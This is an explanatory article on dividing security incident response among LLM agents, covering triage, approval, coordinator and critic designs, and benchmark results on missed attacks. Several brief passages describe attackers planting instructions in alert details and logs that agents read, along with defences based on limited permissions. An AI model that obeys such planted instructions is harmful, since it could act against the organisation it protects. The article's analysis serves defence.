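# Multi-agent incident response: how AI agents share triage, remediation and approval, and where checks belong

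## Incident response and the agents that take part in it

Incident response is the work of finding an attack on an organisation's computer systems, limiting the damage, removing the attacker and restoring service. In larger organisations, this work falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the systems for attacks. Since 2023, researchers and software companies have built agents on large language models to take over parts of it. Some SOCs now divide an incident among several agents, much as human teams have long divided it among people. One agent judges the alert, another plans the fix and a third approves it.

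The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the current official account of incident response by people in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of its Special Publication 800-61. It distinguishes events from incidents. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks or threatens to break laws or security policies. A security operations centre (SOC) sees far more events than incidents and spends much of its time telling them apart.

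### One alert, from detection to review

In an invented example, a detection tool issues an alert at 02:10, which is a notice that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. A backup service account has logged in to 40 servers in five minutes. A service account is used by a program rather than a person, and the backup software uses this one to copy files. An administrator may have set up a new backup job, or someone may have stolen the password. Disabling the account would lock out a thief, but it would also stop a payment process that depends on the account.

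The alert comes from a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from servers and network devices in one place, where analysts can search them and rules can match patterns across machines. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use such tools to filter events down to a number that people can read, and to tune them until false alarms and missed attacks both fall to acceptable levels. These two aims conflict, because a rule loose enough to catch a thief with the backup password will also fire whenever an administrator adds a backup job.

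The next step is triage, the decision whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it to a person or a further stage. In many SOCs a first-level analyst makes this decision, often within minutes. NIST uses "escalation" more narrowly, to mean adding resources or time, and uses "elevation" when higher management becomes involved. Nelson and colleagues call for a preliminary review that verifies the incident and estimates its severity and urgency. They also tell teams not to handle incidents in order of arrival, and suggest ranking them by factors such as how critical the asset is, how far the attacker seems to have got and how hard recovery would be.

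The backup account ranks high by those factors. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly summary of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes ransomware groups that deliberately target backup systems so that victims cannot restore their data and have to pay or rebuild. But accessing 40 servers at two in the morning can also be normal for backup software, so the alert alone does not show whether this is an attack.

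So a more experienced analyst investigates, reconstructing the sequence of events, finding the root cause and looking for traces on machines not yet reported as affected. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that skips this last search may underestimate the incident and leave the attacker active elsewhere. For the backup account, the useful evidence would be the machine the logins came from, any change record for a new job, and what the account did on each server after logging in. The analysts should also record their own actions and protect that record from tampering.

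If the password was stolen, the next step is remediation, which means acting on live systems to contain the attack, remove it and restore service. Containment keeps the incident from spreading. Eradication removes the attacker's means of staying or returning, for instance by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and closing the vulnerability that let the attacker in. Recovery brings systems back, often from backups, but in this example a thief with the backup account may have altered the backups. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking restoration material for signs of compromise before using it, then checking the restored systems before they go back online.

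Responders may also wait and watch an intruder for a while. This can show how far the intrusion goes, but it gives the intruder time to reach more systems. Nelson and colleagues advise talking to the legal department before trying it.

The last step is a review, which produces a written account of the incident, the actions taken and the lessons. The previous revision, from 2012, put this step at the end of a four-phase cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The 2025 text replaces the cycle with three response functions (Detect, Respond and Recover), supported by three broader ones (Govern, Identify and Protect), and lessons can feed back at any time. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were relatively rare in 2012 and teams usually finished with them in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or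 months. They also dropped detailed instructions because these change too often for a single document, so each organisation has to write its own.

### Playbooks and what they leave out

Organisations write those instructions largely as playbooks, which are sequences of response steps for a type of incident. A playbook can be a page that an analyst follows or a program that runs on SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software. For a suspicious service account, the program might look up the account's owner, pull its recent logins from the SIEM, open a ticket and, above some threshold, disable the account.

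At 02:10 that last step does harm if the logins came from a new backup job. The threshold is crossed under both explanations, and the playbook has no branch for the payment process unless its author knew about it. Like similar work, *Toward Robust Security Orchestration and Automated Response in Security Operations Centers* (2025), by researchers at Pusan National University and the company SmartM2M, treats this as a general weakness. It lists restricted flexibility, weak support for complex logic and the difficulty of maintaining large playbooks as tools and threats change. The researchers were proposing a replacement, in which a language model writes the workflow to fit each event, so they had some reason to emphasize the faults. But the maintenance problem is real, because someone has to foresee the need for every branch.

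An engineer can read a fixed playbook in advance and know what it will do in a given case. Much of this predictability is lost when a language model chooses its own steps.

### Why one person proposes and another approves

Disabling the backup account is risky, so in a careful organisation the analyst who wants to do it needs someone else's agreement. Security people call this separation of duties. NIST's framework lists separation of duties and least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs) as principles for setting access permissions. Nelson and colleagues say that an incident response policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and that leadership may keep the decision on high-impact actions such as shutting down a critical service.

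The rule limits the damage that a single mistaken, dishonest or impersonated employee can do. It also helps because an analyst who has spent half an hour building a case that a password was stolen is badly placed to notice what is wrong with it. The second person may also know something the analyst does not. For example, the owner of the payment process knows what happens if payments stop at 02:30, and whether they can run under another account until morning.

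Requiring a second approval slows the response, so organisations exempt some actions from the rule. Nelson and colleagues suggest configuring tools to quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network automatically, while leaving incident handlers free to choose containment actions manually. The rule also protects less than it appears to if the approver sees only a line reading "stolen password, disable account", because a second approval adds very little when nobody has examined the claim.

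### What an agent consists of

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and describe an agent by the loop it runs. A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns an answer, whereas an agent observes the current state, selects an action, carries it out and reasons about the result, repeating these steps, perhaps many times, before it finishes. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, also stress that the model is a core component of the agent but not all of it.

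It helps to divide an incident response agent into five parts. An agent that triages the 02:10 alert has a *model*, which produces its reasoning, and *instructions*, such as a task description and escalation criteria. Its *tools* might be a SIEM search and a lookup in the register of approved changes. Its *permissions* are what the credentials behind those tools allow. Its *context* is all the information available to the model when it makes a decision: the alert, the search results so far, and any notes the system has kept from earlier steps.

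Permissions are worth considering separately from tools, though people tend to treat them together. The same account-management tool is nearly harmless with a read-only credential and dangerous with an administrator's. Removing permissions limits the harm an agent's bad judgement can do, though it doesn't improve that judgement. It also limits what an attacker gains by compromising the agent. In its annual threat report, summarised in October in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026), Microsoft warned that such an attacker inherits the trust that other services place in the agent.

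When does a system contain several agents? Nie and colleagues call a design multi-agent if it splits the task among specialised agents that communicate through messages, shared memory or delegation, and they complain that authors use the word "agent" inconsistently. The label covers at least three constructions:

- **Several prompts to one model.** The program asks the same model to act as triage analyst, then as planner, then as approver. The roles differ in instructions and context, while any blind spot in the model is common to all of them.
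- **Several models.** Different models fill the roles, so their mistakes may differ, though all of them may still work through one credential.
- **Several separately authorised processes.** Each agent runs under its own identity with its own permissions. The agent that triages the backup alert cannot disable the account, whatever text it produces.

A system can combine separate prompts, different models and separate authorisation, and a vendor's description may not make clear which of these the product uses. Only separate authorisation restricts agents' access as separation of duties restricts people's. Using a different model might supply some of the independent judgement, but separate prompts alone guarantee neither the restriction nor the judgement. The literature has paid more attention to what agents can do than to how to limit them. Nie and colleagues conclude that the field has built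 agents that can act but has not yet bounded their authority or made their behaviour auditable. Designers also have to choose how to divide the work among agents.

### Why SOCs want agents

One reason is the number of alerts. In *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, Kelly (2026) reported a survey by Dropzone AI, a company that sells AI for investigating alerts. The survey found that 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated, and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. Agents also add to the number of alerts. In its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that activity by AI agents now sets off 2.5 times as many threat leads as manually driven activity, and that defenders find it harder to tell malicious behaviour from the expected behaviour of agents.

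The other reason is that attackers move fast. The usual measure has been breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first foothold and the move to a second machine. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) put the 2025 average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began taking data out within four minutes. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives CrowdStrike's first published average, from 2018, as 1 hour and 58 minutes. In the backup example, if a thief made those logins, the thief had already reached a second machine before anyone received the alert.

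Many criminals who break in pass their access to a second group, which carries out the ransomware attack or the theft. Kutscher reports that Mandiant's median time for this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, which is hard for a team that leaves half its alerts unopened.

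Some intrusions are slow. In the same Mandiant data, the median time an intruder stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14, and for espionage it was 122 days. A SOC gains more from thoroughness than from quick reactions when it faces slow intruders.

Reports differ on how much of the speed comes from AI. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The evidence from 2026 is stronger. Columbus reports that by October, CrowdStrike's threat hunters had recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of the year as in the whole of the first, and that these agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker. According to Coker's summary of Microsoft's report, AI cuts the time taken by the steps after a break-in from days to minutes. Yet Rapid7 finds that human operators still drive most of the attacks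 it tracks, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) finds no major change for practical defence. A steep rise in AI-driven attacks from a small base would fit all of these findings. All five companies sell defences, and each counts only the attacks it sees.

On 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws in the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an AI agent gained full control of the system in seconds, then stole data and reached other services. Columbus gives the response times the institute published: 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to a first response and another nine hours to contain it. The institute is not a typical SOC, and its volunteers had to gather in person, but detection still took only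 about one per cent of the total time. Faster triage would have saved this team almost no time, because the hours went into planning, assembling and acting. A wrong decision at those stages can stop a payment process.

Pressure to automate further is likely to grow. Jones (2026) reported on 2 December in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that researchers at Palo Alto Networks expect that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload.

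The most recent figures on how many SOCs use agents are from the Dropzone survey, dated November 2026. In it, 39% of respondents had AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Dropzone has an interest in high numbers, and "AI in production" can mean much less than an agent. Autonomous investigations involve reading evidence and reaching a finding, which an agent can do without permission to change anything. The survey therefore doesn't show how many SOCs have an agent that could disable the backup account at 02:10 on its own authority or with another agent's approval.

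## How the work is divided among agents

One agent could handle the whole 02:10 alert, from the first look at the logins to the decision about the backup account. If several agents share it, the designer has to decide which evidence each one sees, which can change live systems, and which makes the final decision. Most published systems use one of four designs or a combination of them.

| Design | Who sees what | Who may act | Who decides |
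|---|---|---|---|
| One-way sequence | Each agent sees the previous agent's output and whatever the program adds | Usually the last agent, or the program that runs the sequence | The agent that gives the verdict; later agents cannot send the case back |
| Coordinator with specialists | Each specialist sees its own data; the coordinator sees the findings | The coordinator, or the people who read its report | The coordinator |
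| Group discussion | Every agent sees the others' messages | Any agent with the right credential, once the group agrees | The group, by consensus or vote |
| Proposer, challenger and judge | The challenger sees the proposal and, in better versions, the evidence; the judge sees both sides | No agent until the judge has ruled | The judge |

### One-way sequence

In a sequence, each agent finishes its part and passes the result on. For the backup account, a triage agent might conclude that someone has stolen the password. A planner would then propose disabling the account, and an approver would judge the plan. Each later agent depends on the handoff, the message and evidence it receives from the agent before it. If the triage agent never opened the register of approved changes, the planner cannot send it back to look.

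Elastic, which sells search and security software, runs three agents in sequence in its own SOC. The Pattern Finder compares a new alert with the past 30 days of cases from the same detection rule. It passes its output to the L1 Investigation agent, the only one with tools, which can query the logs and reaches a verdict. The Summarizer turns the result into a short note for the analysts, who close the case. An attacker could hide instructions in the event details and case comments that the Pattern Finder reads. Because the Pattern Finder has no tools, those instructions cannot make it run a query, but they could still distort the patterns it passes to the investigator. Elastic argues that withholding tools stops hidden instructions from overriding the Pattern Finder's behaviour, which is therefore only partly right.

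After Elastic launched this system, the share of AI verdicts that matched the analysts' own reasons for closing cases rose from 60% to 92%. Elastic did not change models and credits the extra context it gave the agents, such as the detection engineers' instructions for each rule and the outcomes of past cases. But Elastic seems to have introduced this context and the three-agent design together, so we cannot tell from these figures how much dividing the work contributed. Elastic also added a button that closes a case and marks the AI as correct, which makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing and may have raised the match rate.

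### Coordinator with specialists

A coordinator is the agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. Slack's security engineers adopted a coordinator after trying a simpler design. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* reports that their May 2025 prototype, little more than a 300-word prompt, sometimes cross-referenced evidence impressively and sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its assumptions had mixed success, so the engineers split the investigation into separate model calls, each with one task and a fixed output format, and wrote an application to pass context between them.

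In the resulting system, a Director agent questions four Expert agents, which answer from their own data sources on access, cloud infrastructure, code and threat intelligence. A Critic agent scores the Experts' findings. The Director first asks all four Experts a question, then follows up with one at a time, and decides when the investigation ends. For the backup alert, it could ask the Access Expert where the logins came from while the Code Expert looked for a recent change to the backup configuration. The agents report what they find, and people act on the report.

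Slack's agents share three documents instead of a transcript: the Director's Journal of decisions and hypotheses, the Critic's scored Review, and a Timeline of events the Critic finds credible. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* explains that too little shared context makes an investigation incoherent, while too much encourages confirmation bias.

Every agent reads the Journal, which makes the Experts less independent. Slack published extracts from one investigation of an alert about code loading into an operating system. The Director recorded a preliminary assessment of "false positive" at 09:35, and at 09:40 it noted that all four Experts agreed. The alert was false, but the Experts could read the Director's view before they reported, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate judgements would be.

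In a second, larger system, Elastic uses an ordinary program as the coordinator. The program starts with fixed database queries, which use no model and give the same answer every time. It runs up to 16 of these queries on alerts that involve an internet address, and a match closes the alert before it reaches a model. One query looks for a low-risk login from the same address in the past 24 hours through Okta, an identity service. This would close many harmless alerts but could also close one caused by an intruder working through an employee's own laptop, so the query's safety depends heavily on which detection rules engineers choose to use it with.

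Surviving alerts go to an Initial Triage agent, along with background the program has collected from more than 20 sources. If this agent returns "false positive" with high confidence, the program closes the alert. Otherwise it opens a case and runs specialist agents suited to the alert, such as one for macOS forensics or one for Amazon's cloud logs. The specialists must report what happened without saying whether it looks malicious. A Final Review agent then gives the verdict. It can read the case and Elastic's published threat research, but it cannot query the logs. A high-confidence verdict of "false positive" closes the case, and analysts handle the rest.

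Elastic separates facts from verdicts so that one specialist's interpretation does not bias the final decision. The separation is incomplete because the Final Review agent also reads the Initial Triage agent's assessment in the case. The restriction on queries also means that if nobody looked up whether an administrator had approved a new backup job, the Final Review agent would have to decide without knowing.

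Figma, which makes design software, leaves more of the work to one agent. According to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security*, its triage agent reads the team's whole chat discussion of an alert and does most of the investigating. The newsletter issue tl;dr sec *#342* adds that a sub-agent writes the database queries. The system can also propose code fixes, which its tools save as drafts by default. Figma reports that engineers resolve complex alerts about 70% faster and that on-call staff receive 20% fewer pages, because the system lowers the severity of some alerts. The system therefore affects whether staff are paged, even when its code changes are held as drafts.

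### Group discussion

In a group discussion, agents read one another's messages over several rounds and decide by consensus or vote. An agent that had found the change record could correct one that had assumed a stolen password. Slack, Elastic and Figma put a lead agent or a program in charge instead.

Zefang Liu's 2024 AutoBnB simulations were an early test of discussion among agents in incident response. The agents played Backdoors & Breaches, a tabletop game for training responders. Teams with a leader, without one and with a mixed structure tried to uncover a hidden attack by choosing investigative procedures, and dice helped decide whether a procedure worked. The simulations are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the agents had no real logs to search.

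### Proposer, challenger and judge

One way to divide the work is to have one agent propose a finding or plan, a second look for faults in it and a third settle the dispute. Slack's Critic has the second role, which makes it a reviewer agent, meaning an agent that judges another agent's finding or plan. It can inspect the queries an Expert ran, the raw results and the list of tools that Expert had. The Director acts as judge, but it is hardly neutral because it also chose the questions.

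In one investigation, an Expert judged that credentials were handled securely. The Critic noticed a credential exposed in the command line of a related process, and the Director redirected the investigation to it. Slack then referred the problem to the team that owned the service. A reviewer that saw only the Expert's summary would probably have missed the exposed credential.

Across 170,000 findings, the Critic rated 15.4% as misguided, meaning they lacked evidence or were based on a misreading of it, and another 10.4% as speculative. Without a comparison against human judgement, these ratings cannot show how many sound findings the Critic rejected or how many bad ones it passed. Slack itself raises the worry about false assurance. Its engineers give the Critic a stronger model than the Experts, limit it to judging the findings it is given, and then have it check whether the credible ones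 fit into a single timeline.

Some companies don't use a challenger. *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* (Jessurun and Franklin, 2026) describes a system at TRM Labs in which one agent triages, remediates and approves. For a narrow set of well-understood patterns, the agent finishes the job without asking a person.

### Three calls compared with one

The companies' accounts explain how their systems work but seldom report tests of whether dividing the work helps. Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, tried to measure this with a test framework called MyAntFarm.ai. The paper reports 348 trials, but 116 are a simulated human baseline that involved no people. The other 232 used TinyLlama, a very small model with about one billion parameters, on a single invented incident. A login service starts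 failing after an update to version 2.4.0, and the right response is to return to version 2.3.0 and check the database connections. In half of these trials, one call to the model requested a diagnosis, a fix and a risk assessment, while in the other half, three successive calls to the same model requested one each.

The three-call version scored 0.692 out of 1 on average and the single call 0.403. Drammeh counts anything above 0.5 as actionable, so all of the three-call answers passed and only 1.7% of the others did. The score is a weighted sum:

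*Decision quality = 0.4 × validity + 0.3 × specificity + 0.3 × correctness*

Every answer received full marks for validity, so both versions started from 0.4, and the single call scored barely above that. A program scored specificity by searching the text for details such as version numbers and commands, and correctness by counting the words an answer shared with the reference solution.

The two versions had different prompts, and the differences matter for these scores. The planning prompt in the three-call version requires commands, version numbers and configuration settings, and tells the model to be concrete. The single prompt asks for specific commands but does not mention version numbers. As Drammeh prints it, the single prompt also omits the number of the earlier software version. The third call's prompt supplies that number, and the scoring key gives credit for it.

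All 116 three-call answers also received the same score, which is odd because the settings allowed the model's output to vary. The program around the model may have made the scores identical. A fair test would give a single call the planner's wording and the same facts. Until someone runs that test, the more specific prompts are the more likely explanation for the gain.

Elastic's production data suggest the same conclusion. In *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt compared the company's specialised agents with one general agent that loads instructions from a library of 14 "skills" as needed. Investigating a Windows alert cost $0.69 with the specialised agents and $3.42 with the general one.

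Jewitt then compared two single agents, the general agent and the macOS specialist, on the same four macOS alerts. The specialist averaged 4 model calls, while the general agent averaged 12. The specialist traced the chain of processes behind the alert in all four cases, and the general agent did so in two. Jewitt attributes the difference mainly to the specialist's prompt, which sets out its method, so it spends fewer calls working out what to do next. Four alerts is a very small sample, and Jewitt measured efficiency and consistency but did not count missed attacks.

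### Results across many kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, design and task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks. The designs were a single agent, a coordinator with three agents, a group discussion, a hybrid of the last two, and independent agents whose answers a program simply joined. All designs had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so messages between agents used computing that a single agent could spend on the task.

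| Benchmark | Single agent solved | Team with coordinator solved | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The worst result, a change of −70.0%, came from independent agents on the Minecraft tasks. The average change across all team designs and benchmarks was −0.3%.

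Two examples from the research help explain the spread. For a question about a merger, three agents could work at the same time, one on the regulatory news, one on the company filings and one on the likely effect on operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. The coordinated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although every agent could already see the inventory.

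Incident response includes both parallel and sequential work. Agents could at the same time search the login records, the change register and the servers for traces of the backup account. Disabling the account while keeping payments running must be done in order, because each step depends on the one before.

However, none of the six benchmarks tests incident response. The closest is the set of command-line tasks, which includes system administration and security, and the coordinator lowered scores on it. Each configuration attempted only 20 of those tasks, so its score is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way.

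Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that it is only partly possible to predict which design will suit a new task. Their 20-parameter statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in success in cross-validation (R² = 0.373). A four-parameter version using only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

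The full model picked the best design for 87% of the configurations held back from the fitting, but those came from the same benchmarks as the data used to fit it. For each of three newer language models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best.

The researchers also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. If so, dividing work among agents will become less useful as models improve. The pattern fits 94% of the model-and-benchmark pairs in the software and command-line tests. However, the statistical term for this effect is no longer significant (p = 0.105) after correcting for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The researchers cite a stronger result, p = 0.004, but it belongs to a different term, which shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for several.

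Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The researchers derived these figures from traces, the text the agents produced while working, by estimating how much extra work came from coordination failures. The figures cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks.

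A separate, task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates allow a rough check. A single agent solved 46.6% of tasks and failed on 53.4%. Independent agents solved 37.0% and failed on 63.0%, which gives a ratio of 1.18. Teams with a coordinator solved 46.3%, which gives 1.01. Teams that communicated did better than teams that did not, but the difference was far smaller than in the trace-level figures. Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for the other factors (p = 0.658).

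Slack saves money by giving the Experts the cheapest models and the Director the most expensive. But when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models under a coordinator, the teams did slightly better with the strong model as a specialist than as the coordinator. The differences were only two to five percentage points on one web-research benchmark, and those teams had no Critic, so this is only a reason for Slack to test the arrangement.

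### What division changes

Dividing an incident among agents barely improves accuracy on average, so the better reason to do it is to limit each agent's permissions. The agent that reads the backup server's logs is the most exposed to text planted by an attacker, and it does not need a credential that can disable accounts. This benefit requires separate credentials, but it does not depend on the team reasoning better than one agent.

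The other benefit of dividing the work is that agents can work in parallel. Elastic says its system needs less than three minutes for an investigation that takes an analyst 30 minutes, although much of that saving comes from automation that a single agent would also provide. Databricks turned to specialised agents because its analysts had been leaving low-severity alerts until they had time. However, multiple agents use more computation. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a team with a coordinator averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

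But agents can lose context at each handoff. The triage agent may find that the logins came from the usual backup server but omit this from its summary, so the planner never receives it. A good coordinator can make up for some of these losses. Kim and colleagues found that errors from omitted context fell to 8.3% with a coordinator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. But teams also made errors that a single agent cannot, such as misreading a message or conflicting over who does what. The figure for these errors was 1.8% with a coordinator and 12.4% in the more complicated hybrid.

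Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose the team disables the backup account, payments stop, and an analyst then discovers that the logins came from a new backup job. The triage agent misread the logins, the planner accepted that reading, and the approver checked only that the plan followed from it. Elastic's system tags every automatic closure with the query or verdict that caused it, so an analyst can find the step that closed an alert. Finding the step that went wrong takes longer, because the agent that closed the case may have reasoned correctly from an incomplete file.

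## Triage: how agents close or escalate an alert

An incomplete file is most harmful at triage, because closing an alert usually ends the case. The agent that receives the 02:10 alert starts with only the name of the backup account, the list of 40 servers, the login times and the detection rule that fired. It has to choose its own searches. It might query the SIEM to find which machine the logins came from, what else that machine did in the past hour, and when the account logged in on previous nights. Every search needs something to look for and a time window, and a poor choice of either can return nothing even when the evidence exists.

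The agent reads the results and judges whether they are enough. If they aren't, it searches again until it reaches a conclusion or runs out of permitted searches. Then it dismisses or escalates the alert. The judgement that the evidence is sufficient is easy to overlook, because the agent often stops searching and answers without recording that judgement.

### Why a wrong dismissal costs more

If the logins came from a new backup job and the agent escalates them, an analyst spends perhaps 20 minutes on the alert and closes it. But if a thief made the logins and the agent dismisses them, the planner never receives a case and the approver has no plan to examine. The later checks can't undo this mistake because they apply only to escalated alerts.

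A simple calculation shows how sure an agent should be before it closes an alert. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is a real attack, *C* the cost of having an analyst look at it, and *M* the cost of missing an attack. Escalating costs *C* either way, while dismissing costs *p × M* on average. Dismissal is therefore cheaper only if

*p < C / M*

If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as an analyst's check, the agent should close the alert only when the chance of an attack is below 0.1%. This calculation is simplified, because extra escalations can overload analysts and lead them to make mistakes, and an intruder who gets past one alert may set off another. Even so, the agent shouldn't close an alert about a backup account just because the activity is probably harmless.

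### Five ways of organising one model

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents decide whether to close or escalate an alert. They built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, by replaying four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The logs include a staged attack on a company, and the dataset's publishers had labeled the events that belonged to it. The researchers hid these labels from the agents.

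*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), which presents an earlier benchmark, supplied a relevant network recording with each of its 135 triage alerts. In ALERT-BENCH, an agent receives only the alert, a list of hosts and four search tools, and must find the evidence itself.

The test sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on all of them in five different ways and scored the results with several measures. The false-negative rate is the share of real attack alerts that the agent wrongly dismisses:

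*False-negative rate = missed attacks / all attacks*

Investigation load is the share of all alerts that the agent sends to an analyst:

*Investigation load = (attacks escalated + harmless alerts escalated) / all alerts*

The simplest approach, Direct-Prompt, missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 40.4%. It escalated the other 134 and one harmless alert, so its investigation load was 135 of 1,247 alerts, or 10.8%. The table gives both measures for all five approaches. Some of the counts are calculated from the paper's totals and scores.

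| Approach | How the model works | Attack alerts missed | False-negative rate | Investigation load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 40.4% | 10.8% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 | 51.1% | 14.0% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | 116 | 51.6% | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision | 122 | 54.2% | 8.5% |
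| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 | 70.2% | 10.9% |

A perfect agent would have escalated exactly the 225 attack alerts, for a load of 18.0%. All five approaches fall below that, so their low loads reflect missed attacks rather than efficiency. Chain-of-Verification performed worst, even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

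These figures count alerts, and a single intrusion can set off many. The attacker's search for hidden web pages produced 126 of the attack alerts, and a scan for weaknesses in the website software WordPress produced another 94. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 attack alerts, so an analyst would have learned of the campaign under any of the approaches. The 40.4% shows how little a single dismissal can be trusted, which matters most when an intruder sets off only one alert.

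### When a search finds nothing

The agents often treated empty search results as proof that an alert was harmless. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The agents dismissed nearly all harmless alerts whether or not their searches found anything, and the dismissal rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points.

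Across the five approaches, agents closed 1,148 cases without having found any records. Of these, 211 (18.4%) were attacks, compared with 18.0% of alerts in the whole sample. Finding no records was therefore almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. Closing such cases still looks successful because most alerts are harmless, so an agent that closes cases for a bad reason is right about four times in five.

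The link may not be entirely causal, since attacks that leave few records could also be harder to recognise. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both agents found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct a similar 79. ReAct did worse overall partly because its searches more often found nothing. Empty searches explain only some of the failures, since in 391 of the 602 missed cases the agent had found at least one record and still closed the alert.

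A search can come back empty because the time window is wrong, another log writes the account's name differently, or nobody collected the relevant log. In a later test by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent searched for a web path that the attacker had requested only once during a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and the agent closed the case. Searching for the address behind the request might have revealed the rest of the scan.

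### Reviewing a decision in the same context

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both have the model review its decision with the whole investigation still in its context. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 correct ones wrong.

The reviews were better than random, although these totals suggest otherwise. Before the review, Self-Refine had decided about 1,130 alerts correctly and 117 wrongly. The review corrected 14% of the wrong decisions and made 7% of the right ones wrong, so it was twice as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. It still did more harm than good because there were almost ten times as many right decisions as wrong ones. To offset these new errors, it would have had to correct 79 of the original 117.

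This helps explain why self-review does better in studies of other tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), self-correction raised accuracy on every benchmark when results were pooled across models. On the hardest benchmarks it spoiled up to 13.25% of all answers, a larger share than either review spoiled in ALERT-BENCH, but hard benchmarks also leave many wrong first answers to correct. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), revision raised a small Llama model's score on school mathematics by 25.5 percentage points, although it spoiled 19.1% of the answers that had been right.

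Mathematics problems also contain everything needed to solve them, whereas the missing evidence about an alert is in the logs. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 reversals without retrieving any new records.

The Self-Refine review raised false alarms from 8 to 65 and reduced the number of attack alerts caught by about six. The Chain-of-Verification review reduced that number from 121 to 67, which is far worse when missing an attack does much more harm than wasting an analyst's time.

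There is some reason to expect a reviewer to do better with a fresh context. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this more directly by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. A reviewer in a new session, which saw only the finished work, scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were valid. In the original session, a single review scored 27.1% and a second review scored 21.7%. The difference between the new session and the single review could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

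The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after averaging all the runs and excluding one whose records could not be verified. The evidence for a fresh context is therefore modest, and even the fresh reviewer found only about a quarter of the errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that a different model finds partly different errors. Two models can still miss the same attack.

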